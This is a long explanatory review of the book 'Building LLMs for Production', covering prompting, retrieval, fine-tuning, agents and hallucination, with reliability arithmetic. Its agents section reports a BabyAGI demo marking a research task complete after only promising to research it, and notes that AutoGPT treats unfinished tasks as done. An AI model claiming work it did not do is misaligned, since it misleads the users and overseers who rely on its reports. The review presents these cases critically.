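# "Building LLMs for Production" by Louis-François Bouchard and Louie Peters: what the book teaches, how it treats reliability, and how it was received

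## The book, its authors and its central argument

*Building LLMs for Production* is a practical guide for readers who want to build software products on existing large language models. The training company Towards AI published it in May 2024 and released a revised edition that October. The book is about 470 pages long, and its subtitle, "Enhancing LLM Abilities and Reliability with Prompting, Fine-Tuning, and RAG", describes the contents fairly well. According to Towards AI's launch post, *Introducing “Building LLMs for Production”* (2024), readers need intermediate Python to follow the code but no programming knowledge to follow the explanations of concepts.

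A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token of text, which is a word or part of a word. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including any instructions, examples and documents. A hallucination is fluent, confident output that is false or unsupported. A framework is a code library with ready-made parts for LLM applications, and the book relies on two, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The subtitle mentions retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means finding relevant documents and putting them in the prompt, and fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour.

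Louis-François Bouchard and Louie Peters co-founded Towards AI, where Bouchard is chief technology officer and Peters is chief executive. Bouchard left a PhD at the Montreal institute Mila and runs the YouTube channel What's AI. Peters came from investment research at J.P. Morgan. They wrote the book with more than ten other people at the company over about a year and a half, according to Bouchard's *The AI Engineer's toolkit* (2024).

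### From three free courses to a book

Much of the material is older than the book. *Gen AI 360* (2023), published by the database company Activeloop in June 2023, announced a free certification programme with Intel and Towards AI. Towards AI wrote three courses for it: one on LangChain and vector databases (which search by similarity of meaning), one on training and fine-tuning, and one on RAG. About 30,000 students took them, by the company's own count.

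Activeloop's courses and Towards AI's *Building LLMs for Production* share some titles. The lesson list in *Course Intro*, for the first course, has "Managing Outputs with Output Parsers" followed directly by "Improving Our News Articles Summarizer". The book's table of contents on the O'Reilly learning platform lists the same two titles as Tutorials 1 and 2 of chapter 7. "Understanding Hallucinations and Bias" is a lesson in Activeloop's second course and a section of the book's chapter 3.

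In one case, the book and an Activeloop lesson share more than a title. *Guarding Against Undesirable Outputs with the Self-Critique Chain* has two worked examples, a mentor for students and a customer-service chatbot. The notebooks for Tutorials 4 and 5 of chapter 8 still have the lesson's name on the book's resource page, Towards AI's *Building AI for Production*.

Anyone can read the book's table of contents, the argument of its introduction, the opening of its preface, its code notebooks and the course lessons. Only buyers and O'Reilly subscribers can read the full text of the chapters. A lesson and a chapter with the same title may have different wording, so a claim in a lesson is good evidence of what Towards AI taught in the course but only indirect evidence of what the book's chapters contain.

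The courses also explain some of the book's choice of tools. The self-critique lesson stores its documents in Deep Lake, a vector database made by Activeloop, and the e-book's sales page, Towards AI's *Building LLMs for Production*, lists Deep Lake among the topics. Towards AI credits experts from Activeloop and LlamaIndex, two firms whose products the book teaches, with helping to curate it. Their involvement is a reason not to read the choice of tools as the result of a neutral comparison, though it is no reason to distrust the code.

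### Twelve chapters, two editions

The second edition runs in this order:

1. Introduction to LLMs
2. LLM Architectures and Landscape
3. LLMs in Practice (hallucination, bias, control of outputs, evaluation)
4. Introduction to Prompting
5. Retrieval-Augmented Generation
6. Introduction to LangChain & LlamaIndex
7. Prompting with LangChain
8. Indexes, Retrievers, and Data Preparation
9. Advanced RAG
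10. Agents (programs in which a model chooses its own next action)
11. Fine-Tuning
12. Deployment and Optimization

Five of the book's twelve chapters (5 to 9) cover retrieval or the two frameworks, so the book focuses more on RAG than its balanced subtitle suggests.

The biggest change from the first edition is in the middle chapters. The first edition introduced LangChain and LlamaIndex in chapter 5 and reached RAG only in chapter 7. The second covers RAG first and has the reader build a basic pipeline without a framework, starting from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts, so that similar texts lie close together) and a measure of the similarity between them. Towards AI explains on the resource page that readers who know the mechanism can use the frameworks better, do without them, or cope when they change. A new chapter 8 covers the work that comes before retrieval, such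 as loading data and splitting long documents into pieces.

Chapter 4 gained a section on prompt injection, an attack in which someone inserts instructions into the text a model reads. According to Towards AI's *Building LLMs for Production Gets a Massive Update!* (2024), the deployment chapter gained instructions for running open models on four cloud services and a case study of Google's Gemma 2 that covers distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The opening chapters now cover newer models and benchmarks and include more examples from industry.

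The list of changes has the entry "Only structural updates" for the chapters on advanced RAG, agents and fine-tuning. These chapters cover the most advanced techniques, and chapter 9 also covers how to measure whether a RAG system works. Readers who bought the second edition for newer thinking on these topics got the first edition's content in a new arrangement. A library record of the first edition, under Bouchard and Peters (2024), *Building LLMs for production*, has the same ISBN as O'Reilly's listing of the October revision, so the ISBN doesn't help to tell the editions apart.

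### The "march of 9s"

The book justifies its choice of topics in a section of the introduction titled "Why Prompt Engineering, Fine-Tuning, and RAG?", which the launch post reprints. The section starts from the premise that off-the-shelf models are unreliable. They lack specialist knowledge, handle unfamiliar terms badly, and sometimes fail to use information they have been given. They also hallucinate, which is especially awkward in a product because models have trouble distinguishing recalled information from invented information, and the resulting errors are hard for people to spot.

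Towards AI uses a term from self-driving cars, the "march of 9s", for the long process of turning a basic prompt into a tool that people can depend on. Reliability rises from 90% to 99% and onward, one nine at a time, until it reaches human level, and each step cuts failures by a factor of ten. An O'Reilly article traces the phrase to Andrej Karpathy's years at Tesla and adds a point missing from the introduction, that each nine takes roughly as much engineering as the one before. If that is right, a team whose demo works nine times in ten has done perhaps a third of the work towards 99.9%.

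The third premise is that developers have four main tools for improving reliability: prompting, RAG, fine-tuning and a tailored user interface. The introduction gives plausible reasons for this, for instance that RAG lets a user trace an answer to its source, but it doesn't measure how much reliability any of the tools adds, alone or combined. A sceptical reader could therefore accept the first two premises and still doubt that these tools get a product past 99% reliability.

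The fourth tool in the introduction's list, the interface, is also oddly placed, since no chapter or section title in the table of contents mentions interface design. The list in the opening of the book's preface, which is free to read as O'Reilly's *Preface*, has "Tools Use" instead. The preface's list fits the book better, since the agents chapter covers tools.

Towards AI wrote in 2024 that, because of the limits of LLMs, companies mostly used them as chatbots and "copilots", with a person fully in the loop, and seldom for unsupervised tasks. The near-term goal is therefore an assistant useful enough to justify the supervision it needs. The authors expected the next generation of models to include part of the toolkit, and the best products to come from firms that tailor the toolkit to one industry and bring their own data.

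### What the nines are worth

The introduction does not specify whether the percentage counts answers, steps, or whole tasks, and the difference is large. The O'Reilly article gives a small example, a simulation in which an LLM played blackjack and at first passed only 37% of its runs. If the model miscounted the player's total on the third card, it based every later decision in that hand on a wrong number.

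A short calculation, which is not in the book, shows the size of the effect. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then *p*¹⁰. The last column below gives the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls below 50%.

| Success rate per step | All ten steps succeed | Steps until the odds fall below half |
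|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

Each step of a ten-step product therefore needs an error rate about one-tenth of the rate promised for the whole product. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of an error-free run falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. When *p* is already high, a small increase therefore allows much longer tasks. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single answers, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

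All of this assumes that each step succeeds independently at the same rate and that errors are never repaired. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions and test whether the rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked for a running total as the words arrived one per turn. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant 99% success rate per step, its accuracy would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

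To find out why, they edited the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. When they planted errors in the record, accuracy fell further. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this second effect. The effect does not change the table, where a run has already failed after one error, but it matters for products that can tolerate an early mistake.

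Assuming that steps fail independently can also make reliability estimates too pessimistic. Suppose half of a product's tasks are easy, with every step certain to succeed, and half are hard, with an 80% chance of success per step. The average step still succeeds 90% of the time, but 55% of ten-step tasks succeed instead of the predicted 35%, because the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) applies this old point from demography to AI agents. Toby Ord had proposed in 2025 that an agent runs a constant risk of failure per minute of human-equivalent work, and in 2026 concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. The paper argues that success rates across many different tasks cannot settle the question, because a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same apparent decline. For developers, this means running the same task many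 times instead of multiplying the average success rate per step.

The table excludes repair, which any sensible product tries to provide. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The study covered only failed runs, and an LLM did the annotation, so the figures don't measure how often agents recover in general. They do suggest that the record often contains information that agents could use for a repair.

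Human review matters to the argument because a reviewer who catches and fixes nine out of ten errors raises a step's reliability from 90% to 99%, the same improvement as engineering that cuts errors tenfold. But the reviewer has to notice the errors, and according to the introduction's first premise, hallucinated ones are hard to notice.

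## Prompting, retrieval, fine-tuning and agents as the book teaches them

A developer working with an existing model can change four things. Prompting changes the wording of the input, and RAG changes the knowledge supplied with it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An agent changes the control flow by letting the model pick the next step instead of following an order the programmer fixed in advance. Prompting and RAG don't change the model itself, so they are easy to try and undo.

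### Prompting

Towards AI compares prompting to delegating work to a colleague. The developer gives detailed instructions and splits a big job into smaller ones. Errors compound across steps, so if a model completes a whole task 80% of the time, splitting it into four independent steps helps only if each step succeeds more than about 94.6% of the time (0.946⁴ ≈ 0.80). Small steps are often easy enough to reach that rate, but the developer has to check that they do.

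In few-shot prompting, the developer puts worked examples in the prompt. A prompt for sorting customer emails into "billing" and "technical" might contain six labeled emails followed by the new one. The model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. This suits tasks where the desired format is easier to show than to describe. The book has a tutorial on few-shot prompting in chapter 1 and returns to it in chapter 7 with LangChain's example selectors, code that picks the examples for each new prompt.

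Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. Towards AI explains the technique by saying that each token has a limited "processing bandwidth", which is a loose but reasonable account. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing intermediate steps adds computation before the answer. The steps also leave partial results in the text that the model can use when writing later tokens.

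Step-by-step prompting did not reliably improve results, even on models from the book's period. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested it on abstract puzzles with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller open model and found no overall gain. GPT-3.5 improved on two test sets, but all three models did worse on another two. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), the researchers added "Let's think step-by-step" to questions for GPT-4, which sometimes gave its score before its reasons. When they insisted on reasons first, GPT-4's scores still matched people's judgements less well than with no such instruction.

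The case for chain-of-thought prompting has weakened further because many newer models reason at length without being told to. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (June 2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found that telling models without built-in reasoning to think step by step slightly raised their average accuracy. It also made their answers more variable, so they got some questions wrong that they had been getting right. On reasoning models, the instruction brought little or no benefit and made responses slower. Readers today should probably test chain of thought on their own product's questions and expect less from it than Bouchard and Peters promise in the introduction.

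Self-consistency is the only prompting technique that the introduction describes inaccurately. According to Towards AI, it means asking "multiple versions of the model" the same question and taking the most common answer. The original method, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), uses one model. The developer sends it the same chain-of-thought prompt many times, with some randomness so that the reasoning varies, then ignores the reasoning and takes the most common final answer. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different answers.

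*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the best-known result. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single chain of thought and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains. The vote cut errors by about 41%, which is a large gain, but it took 40 times as many model calls and fell well short of the 90% cut needed for a full "nine" of reliability.

Self-consistency voting corrects random errors but also reinforces systematic ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority of five samples is then right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and taking more samples lowers that further. When wrong answers are spread thinly over many values, the right answer can still win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time.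 The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or labels, which rules out most free-form writing.

### Retrieval, from splitting to answering

The next tool supplies facts. Towards AI defines RAG broadly enough to include simply pasting a document into the prompt, and for a short document that may be all a product needs. When the collection is too big to paste, the product needs a pipeline with four steps:

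1. **Splitting.** A program cuts the documents into chunks. Large chunks mix several subjects, which blurs the search, and small ones can lose the sentence that explains what "it" refers to. Towards AI links to splitters that cut at a fixed character, at the boundaries of program code, or recursively, which means trying large natural breaks first and smaller ones only if a chunk is still too long.
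2. **Embedding.** An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and the program stores the lists.
3. **Similarity search.** When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the program looks for the stored lists closest to it.
4. **Answering.** The program puts the best few chunks in a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

The book measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. For lists *a* and *b* it is

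cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Take a query with the embedding (1, 0, 1), whose length is √2:

| Chunk | Dot product with query | Length of chunk | Cosine similarity |
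|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 3 | √5 | 0.95 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | √3 | 0.82 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A program that fetches two chunks would pass the first two to the model. Both are exactly 1 away from the query in straight-line distance, another common measure, so they would tie on that measure. Cosine similarity separates them because it ignores length and compares only direction. If the program first scales every list to length one, the two measures always give the same ranking.

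The search returns the closest chunks even if none of them contains the answer. A program set to fetch three chunks here would include (0, 1, 0), which has nothing to do with the query. A chunk can also score well because it discusses the right subject, even if it leaves out the fact in question. The book's chapter on advanced RAG gives two remedies for weak search. In reranking, a second model reads the query alongside each fetched chunk and reorders the chunks by relevance. In small-to-big retrieval, the program searches over small chunks, which match precisely, and then gives the model the larger passages around them.

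Towards AI writes that RAG works by "requiring the model to use and source this data". In a basic pipeline, though, the requirement is only a sentence in the prompt, and nothing forces the model to follow it. RAG makes the right answer available and lets a person check the model's answer against a source, but developers still have to measure whether its answer is based on the source.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

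Fine-tuning is for changing how a model habitually responds. Towards AI's examples are turning ordinary sentences into database queries and answering in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. These tasks have a stable pattern, and the developer can collect many examples of input and correct output.

Training all of a large model's weights takes a great deal of memory, so the chapter relies on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method from Microsoft researchers. Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix *W* and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*. The layer then computes with

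*W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W* contains. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, but it can shift the layer's output in only eight independent directions. LoRA assumes that a new task needs few such directions. After training, the developer can add *BA* into *W*, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.

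The course lesson *Deep Dive into LoRA and SFT* also covers QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. This shrinks the weights of a model with 65 billion parameters from about 130 GB to 33 GB, which explains the lesson's figure of one 48 GB graphics card for fine-tuning such a model. According to the lesson, freezing the original weights also reduces the risk of "catastrophic forgetting", where training on a new task destroys older abilities. Freezing does let the developer remove *BA* at any time and get the old model back. But while *BA* is in place, the model runs on the sum of the frozen weights and *BA*, so a badly chosen training set can still damage older abilities.

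The book's first two fine-tuning tutorials apply LoRA to OPT, a family of open models from Meta, one to follow instructions and the other to judge the sentiment of financial text. Tutorial 3 turns to medicine and uses a commercial service.

### The medical extraction tutorial

The corresponding course lesson is *Fine-Tuning using Cohere for Medical Data*. Its data come from BC5CDR, a set of 1,500 papers from the medical database PubMed in which experts marked every disease and chemical and the relations between them. The model is given a paper's abstract and must list its diseases, its chemicals, or which chemical influences which disease. The lesson builds 1,000 examples for each of these three tasks and uploads all 3,000 to the company Cohere, which trains the model on its own machines, so the user writes no training code.

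The lesson then compares Cohere's base model with the fine-tuned one on one text per task. On an abstract about glaucoma, the base model listed two diseases. The fine-tuned model returned eight lines, but three were "neurodegeneration" and two were "glaucoma" and "glaucomas". For chemicals, the base model listed six entries and the fine-tuned model ten, but two of the four additions were abbreviations of chemicals already on the list. The gain was clearest for relations. The base model produced a jumbled sentence in which cirrhosis "influences" a string of symptoms and drugs, while the fine-tuned model gave two clean lines, each linking one chemical to cirrhosis of the liver.

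The lesson concludes that the custom model was better on all three tasks, but three texts are too few to support that conclusion. The lesson reports no accuracy score, although the dataset includes 500 expert-marked test papers that could have been used to compute one. At least the first comparison used enough randomness that a second run could have given a different result. The lesson also lacks a few-shot baseline. Much of the improvement was in format, which two or three examples in the prompt might have fixed without a custom model.

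The printed code also contains an error. A comment reads "Don't use test set", but the line it belongs to skips everything except the test set, so a reader who copied it would train on the papers reserved for checking the result. The error probably didn't affect the lesson's own model, since the stated 1,000 examples per job match the training and validation papers combined, and the test set would have given only 500.

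### The RLHF tutorial

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of outputs, which helps with qualities that are hard to write down as correct outputs. For example, people may struggle to write the ideal reply to a rude customer but still agree on which of two replies is better. The book's Tutorial 4 covers RLHF in three notebooks. Mattral's *LLM Improvement with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* appears to reproduce the matching course lesson, including datasets stored under the course's name, and gives details of the models.

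The first notebook uses supervised training to teach a model that only continues text to respond to questions. It fine-tunes OPT-1.3B, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, on OpenOrca, a collection of question-and-answer pairs. Mattral's version uses a million of these pairs.

**Reward model.** The second notebook trains a separate model to score replies, using Anthropic's "helpfulness/harmless" data. Each item pairs a conversation that human labellers preferred with one they rejected. If the reward model scores them *r*₁ and *r*₂ respectively, the usual training method raises 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), the model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the first.

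**Reinforcement learning.** In the third stage, the model from the first notebook answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the weights in small steps towards higher scores. Towards AI's resource page lists OpenOrca again for this stage, and Mattral names the subset as Alpaca-OrcaChat. This stage needs only the questions, because the reward model's scores replace correct answers. A penalty grows as the model's word choices drift from those of a reference copy. Without it, the model could learn to produce odd, meaningless text that scores well.

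Activeloop's *Deep Dive into RLHF* calls the choice between RLHF and plain supervised training an open question, and warns that the reinforcement stage is expensive, sensitive to its settings and likely to need several restarts. It also describes direct preference optimization, which trains directly on the preferred and rejected replies and needs no reward model. For most of the book's readers, the tutorial is probably more useful as an explanation of how commercial assistants were trained to behave than as a recipe. RLHF also does little for factual reliability, because the reward model is trained on labellers' preferences and labellers can prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

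### Whether to retrieve or fine-tune first

Both RAG and fine-tuning can give a model specialist knowledge, but Towards AI advises that RAG is "usually a better first step" because the developer controls which information the model sees, and experiments run faster and are easier to inspect.

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), by Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, supports the rule with a direct comparison. The study gave small open models extra knowledge through RAG and through fine-tuning, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. RAG did better, both on subjects the models had probably met in their original training and on events too recent to have been included. The models learned new facts poorly from fine-tuning, though they did better when the training text repeated each fact in many different wordings. The result fits the book's case closely but not exactly, because the study continued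 next-token training on documents, while the book mostly teaches training on pairs of inputs and answers. The models were also far weaker than today's.

RAG is also easier to maintain than a fine-tuned model. If a company changes its refund policy, a RAG product needs one new document, while a fine-tuned model needs another round of training and may still sometimes produce the old policy. RAG can restrict a confidential file to users with permission to see it, whereas knowledge in a model's weights is available to everyone who uses the model.

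Many failures that look like missing knowledge have other causes, so the rule applies less widely than it first appears to. In the medical lesson, every disease name was already in the abstract. The base model had not learned to list the names in the form the annotators wanted, and fetching more documents would not have taught it to. A quick test is to paste the needed facts into the prompt by hand. If that corrects the answers, the product needs retrieval; if not, better instructions or examples come next, then fine-tuning. Retrieval and fine-tuning also work well together, for example when a fine-tuned model uses retrieved documents to write answers in a house format.

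### Agents

In the techniques covered so far, the programmer decides the order of steps. A RAG pipeline searches once and then answers, even if the search finds nothing useful, while an agent can search again. The book's chapter 10 and a LangChain lecture from Full Stack Deep Learning (2023) share the same core idea, which is to use the model as a "reasoning engine" that determines how to interact with the outside world. The lecture recommends agents for edge cases and for questions that need several lookups, each depending on the last.

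In an agent loop, the program sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a web search or a database. The model replies with the name of a tool and an input for it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

The book's examples vary this loop. AutoGPT, an open-source project from 2023, writes its own list of sub-tasks and can start other agents to carry them out. BabyAGI, from the same year, keeps a queue of tasks. One model call carries out the first task, another adds new tasks based on the result, and a third reorders the queue. LangChain's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* describes planning as the main difference, since AutoGPT chooses only its next action while BabyAGI plans a sequence. Tutorial 3 uses OpenAI Assistants,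 a hosted service that ran much of the loop on OpenAI's servers. With its function-calling feature, the model returns a function's name and inputs in a fixed format, and the developer's code runs the function.

The course lesson *Exploring the Fascinating World of Autonomous Agents* acknowledges that AutoGPT can get stuck in loops or treat a task as complete when it isn't. The second problem appears in the lesson's own demonstration of BabyAGI, which had at most three rounds to plan a trip to the Grand Canyon. The first round produced a to-do list. The second task was to research the best way to get there from the airport. BabyAGI only wrote a paragraph saying it would look into car rental, public transport and shuttles, then marked the task complete. The code gave it a memory store but no search tool, so it could hardly have done the research. The queue grew from one task to ten after the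 first round and to at least 17 after the second.

The lesson presents this run as a sign of BabyAGI's "ability to handle multi-step tasks in an organized manner", but it is better read as a warning about long tasks. An agent adds steps that can fail, but it also gets chances to repair its errors, because the model sees the result of each action before taking the next. In the Grand Canyon run, nothing compared the result with the task. Requiring one named bus route or road before closing the task would have caught the empty answer.

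## Hallucination, output checks and evaluation

Chapter 3 of the book opens with hallucination. The course lesson of the same name, *Understanding hallucinations and bias*, defines hallucination twice, first as text that is incorrect and not based on reality, then as a confident response that "cannot be grounded in any of its training data". The two definitions often cover the same answers, but not always.

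The lesson's example fits both. The data company Databricks released an open-source language model called Dolly 2.0 in April 2023. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, so it contained nothing about Dolly. When asked whether Dolly was valuable to the open-source community, GPT-3.5 described a closed-source tool for moving data to the cloud. The only correct part of its answer was that Databricks had made Dolly, which the question had more or less supplied.

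The lesson gives four causes of hallucination:

- The training data may lack the knowledge a question needs.
- The model has no reliable way to check facts.
- The training data may include fiction and opinion.
- Developers do not generally optimize models to say "I don't know", so a model without an answer writes the most probable text, which may be false.

The Dolly answer mainly shows what happens when a model lacks the relevant information and answers anyway. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist and finds that the models behave much as they do on rare real ones. This is a problem for specialist products, because their vocabulary is rare and their users often can't spot an invented definition.

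### Three meanings of one word

People use "hallucination" to describe an answer that is false, unsupported by the training data, or unsupported by the documents in the prompt. An answer can have one of these faults without the others.

| Answer | False? | Unsupported by training data? | Unsupported by supplied documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on Dolly | Yes | Yes | No documents supplied |
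| RAG answer that repeats a false document | Yes | Usually | No |
| Lucky guess at a birthday | No | Yes | Yes, if the documents omit it |
| Popular myth learned in training | Yes | No | Yes, unless the documents repeat it |

The differences matter because the faults need different repairs. If a RAG product repeats an error from a document, comparing the answer with its source won't reveal the error, and someone has to correct the document. A lucky guess passes an accuracy test, but a model that guesses will get other questions wrong.

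LlamaIndex's documentation describes RAGChecker, an evaluation tool that distinguishes these cases. It counts incorrect claims as "hallucination" only if they appear in none of the retrieved chunks. Incorrect claims taken from the chunks count as "noise sensitivity", and correct claims found in none of them count as "self-knowledge". The last category still includes both lucky guesses and facts the model had learned, since both are correct and absent from the chunks.

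### Next-token prediction and the reward for guessing

According to the lesson, language models hallucinate because they learn which words tend to follow which, and the most probable words aren't always true. This explanation is about half right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of development, training and the evaluations that follow it, and the evaluations matter as much as the training.

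They start with the base model, the model as it stands after its initial training on a large body of text. Any such model can double as a judge of statements if one treats every statement above a certain probability as valid. Kalai and colleagues test this judge on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

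Here |*V*|/|*E*| is the ratio of valid responses to erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training data at the chosen threshold. Both are usually small. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". So if the judge misclassifies 10% of statements, the base model produces errors at least nearly 20% of the time.

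Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. Their proof assumes error-free training data and applies to any model that closely fits the distribution of language after training, even if it doesn't predict one token at a time.

Hallucination is not inevitable after that stage, though. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to teach models to admit ignorance because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular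 benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but deducting only 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse their ranking. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than *t* confident. At a threshold of 50%, an error loses one point, and the same answers would score −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini per hundred questions.

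This second half of the theory is mostly an argument about incentives, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds some experimental support. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. In RLHF, labellers' preference for confident answers works against this, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), grading by other models makes the problem worse.

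*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the theory published in *Nature*, still names both next-word prediction and accuracy-based evaluation as causes. The course lesson deserves some credit for identifying the missing incentive as its fourth cause in 2023, though it didn't connect the incentive to the way people test models.

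### Sampling settings and supplied documents

The lesson's remedies are adjusting the text generation settings, cleaning the training data, writing precise prompts and retrieving documents. A developer who pays to use a finished model can't clean its training data, so the other three matter more for most readers.

The best-known setting is temperature. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Low temperatures favour the leading token even more, and high ones spread the choice. Suppose a model is choosing between years for a historical event, and its favourite is wrong:

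| Temperature | Wrong favourite | Right year | Another wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Activeloop's *Controlling LLM Outputs* describes temperature as a trade-off between diversity and accuracy, with lower temperatures favouring accuracy. Lowering the temperature improves accuracy only when the model's most probable answer is correct. In the table, the most probable answer is wrong, so lowering the temperature makes that error more common. Majority voting reinforces systematic errors for the same reason.

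Low temperature can also hide inconsistent answers, which are a warning sign. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. At a very low temperature, it would probably have repeated one date, which would have looked more trustworthy without being more accurate. Low temperature is still a sensible default for a product that needs consistent formatting.

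The lesson also covers top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the program in the example would drop the third year and choose between the first two. Frequency and presence penalties discourage repetition. None of these settings gives the model information about which year is right.

Retrieved documents give the model information, and the lesson recommends telling it to write only what it can infer from them. Kalai and colleagues accept that RAG reduces hallucinations, but point out that a model trained to guess can still guess when the search fails. Retrieved documents also don't help a model that miscounts or miscalculates.

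In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o from hallucinating but also made it decline 10% of the questions it could have answered. Ordinary code can also return "I don't know" without calling the model if no chunk passes a minimum relevance score.

Eugene Yan, Bryan Bischof and four other practitioners recommended that approach in a May 2024 article for O'Reilly. They put the usual rate of factual inconsistency at 5–10% and said model providers had told them that getting below 2% was hard, even for summaries. A 2% error rate means 98% accuracy, which is short of the second nine in the "march of 9s". Newer models hallucinate less, so these figures describe the book's period better than the present.

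### The self-critique chain

The settings and documents affect what the model writes, and the self-critique chain then checks the draft. In LangChain, the developer writes a principle with three parts: a name, a critique request describing what the output should be like, and a revision request with instructions for fixing a violation. The model critiques its draft against the principle and rewrites the draft if necessary.

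Activeloop's main worked example is a customer-service chatbot that answers from LangChain's documentation. It gives a good answer with sources to an ordinary question about the library. When a user asks for a rude reply, it answers "Go away" and cites no sources. The lesson then adds a "Polite Principle" against offensive language, and the chain rewrites the reply as "I'm sorry, but I'm unable to help you with that."

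The code needs four model calls to produce that sentence:

1. The RAG pipeline writes "Go away."
2. Another call copies the draft word for word, because LangChain's critique class could not accept the RAG pipeline directly.
3. The model critiques the copy.
4. The model rewrites it.

A polite draft needs only three calls because it skips the last one. Each extra principle adds one or two more calls, which have to run in order because each check uses the previous revision. Activeloop warns developers about the extra calls, but the copying step is a poor use of a model, since ordinary code could pass the text along without any risk of changing it.

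The rewrite fixed the tone, the only thing the principle covered. The code passes only the answer to the chain, without the retrieved documents or the user's question, so this check could not have caught a hallucination. A polite answer describing a LangChain feature that doesn't exist would have passed. A factual check would need to give the checker the documents and ask whether they support each claim.

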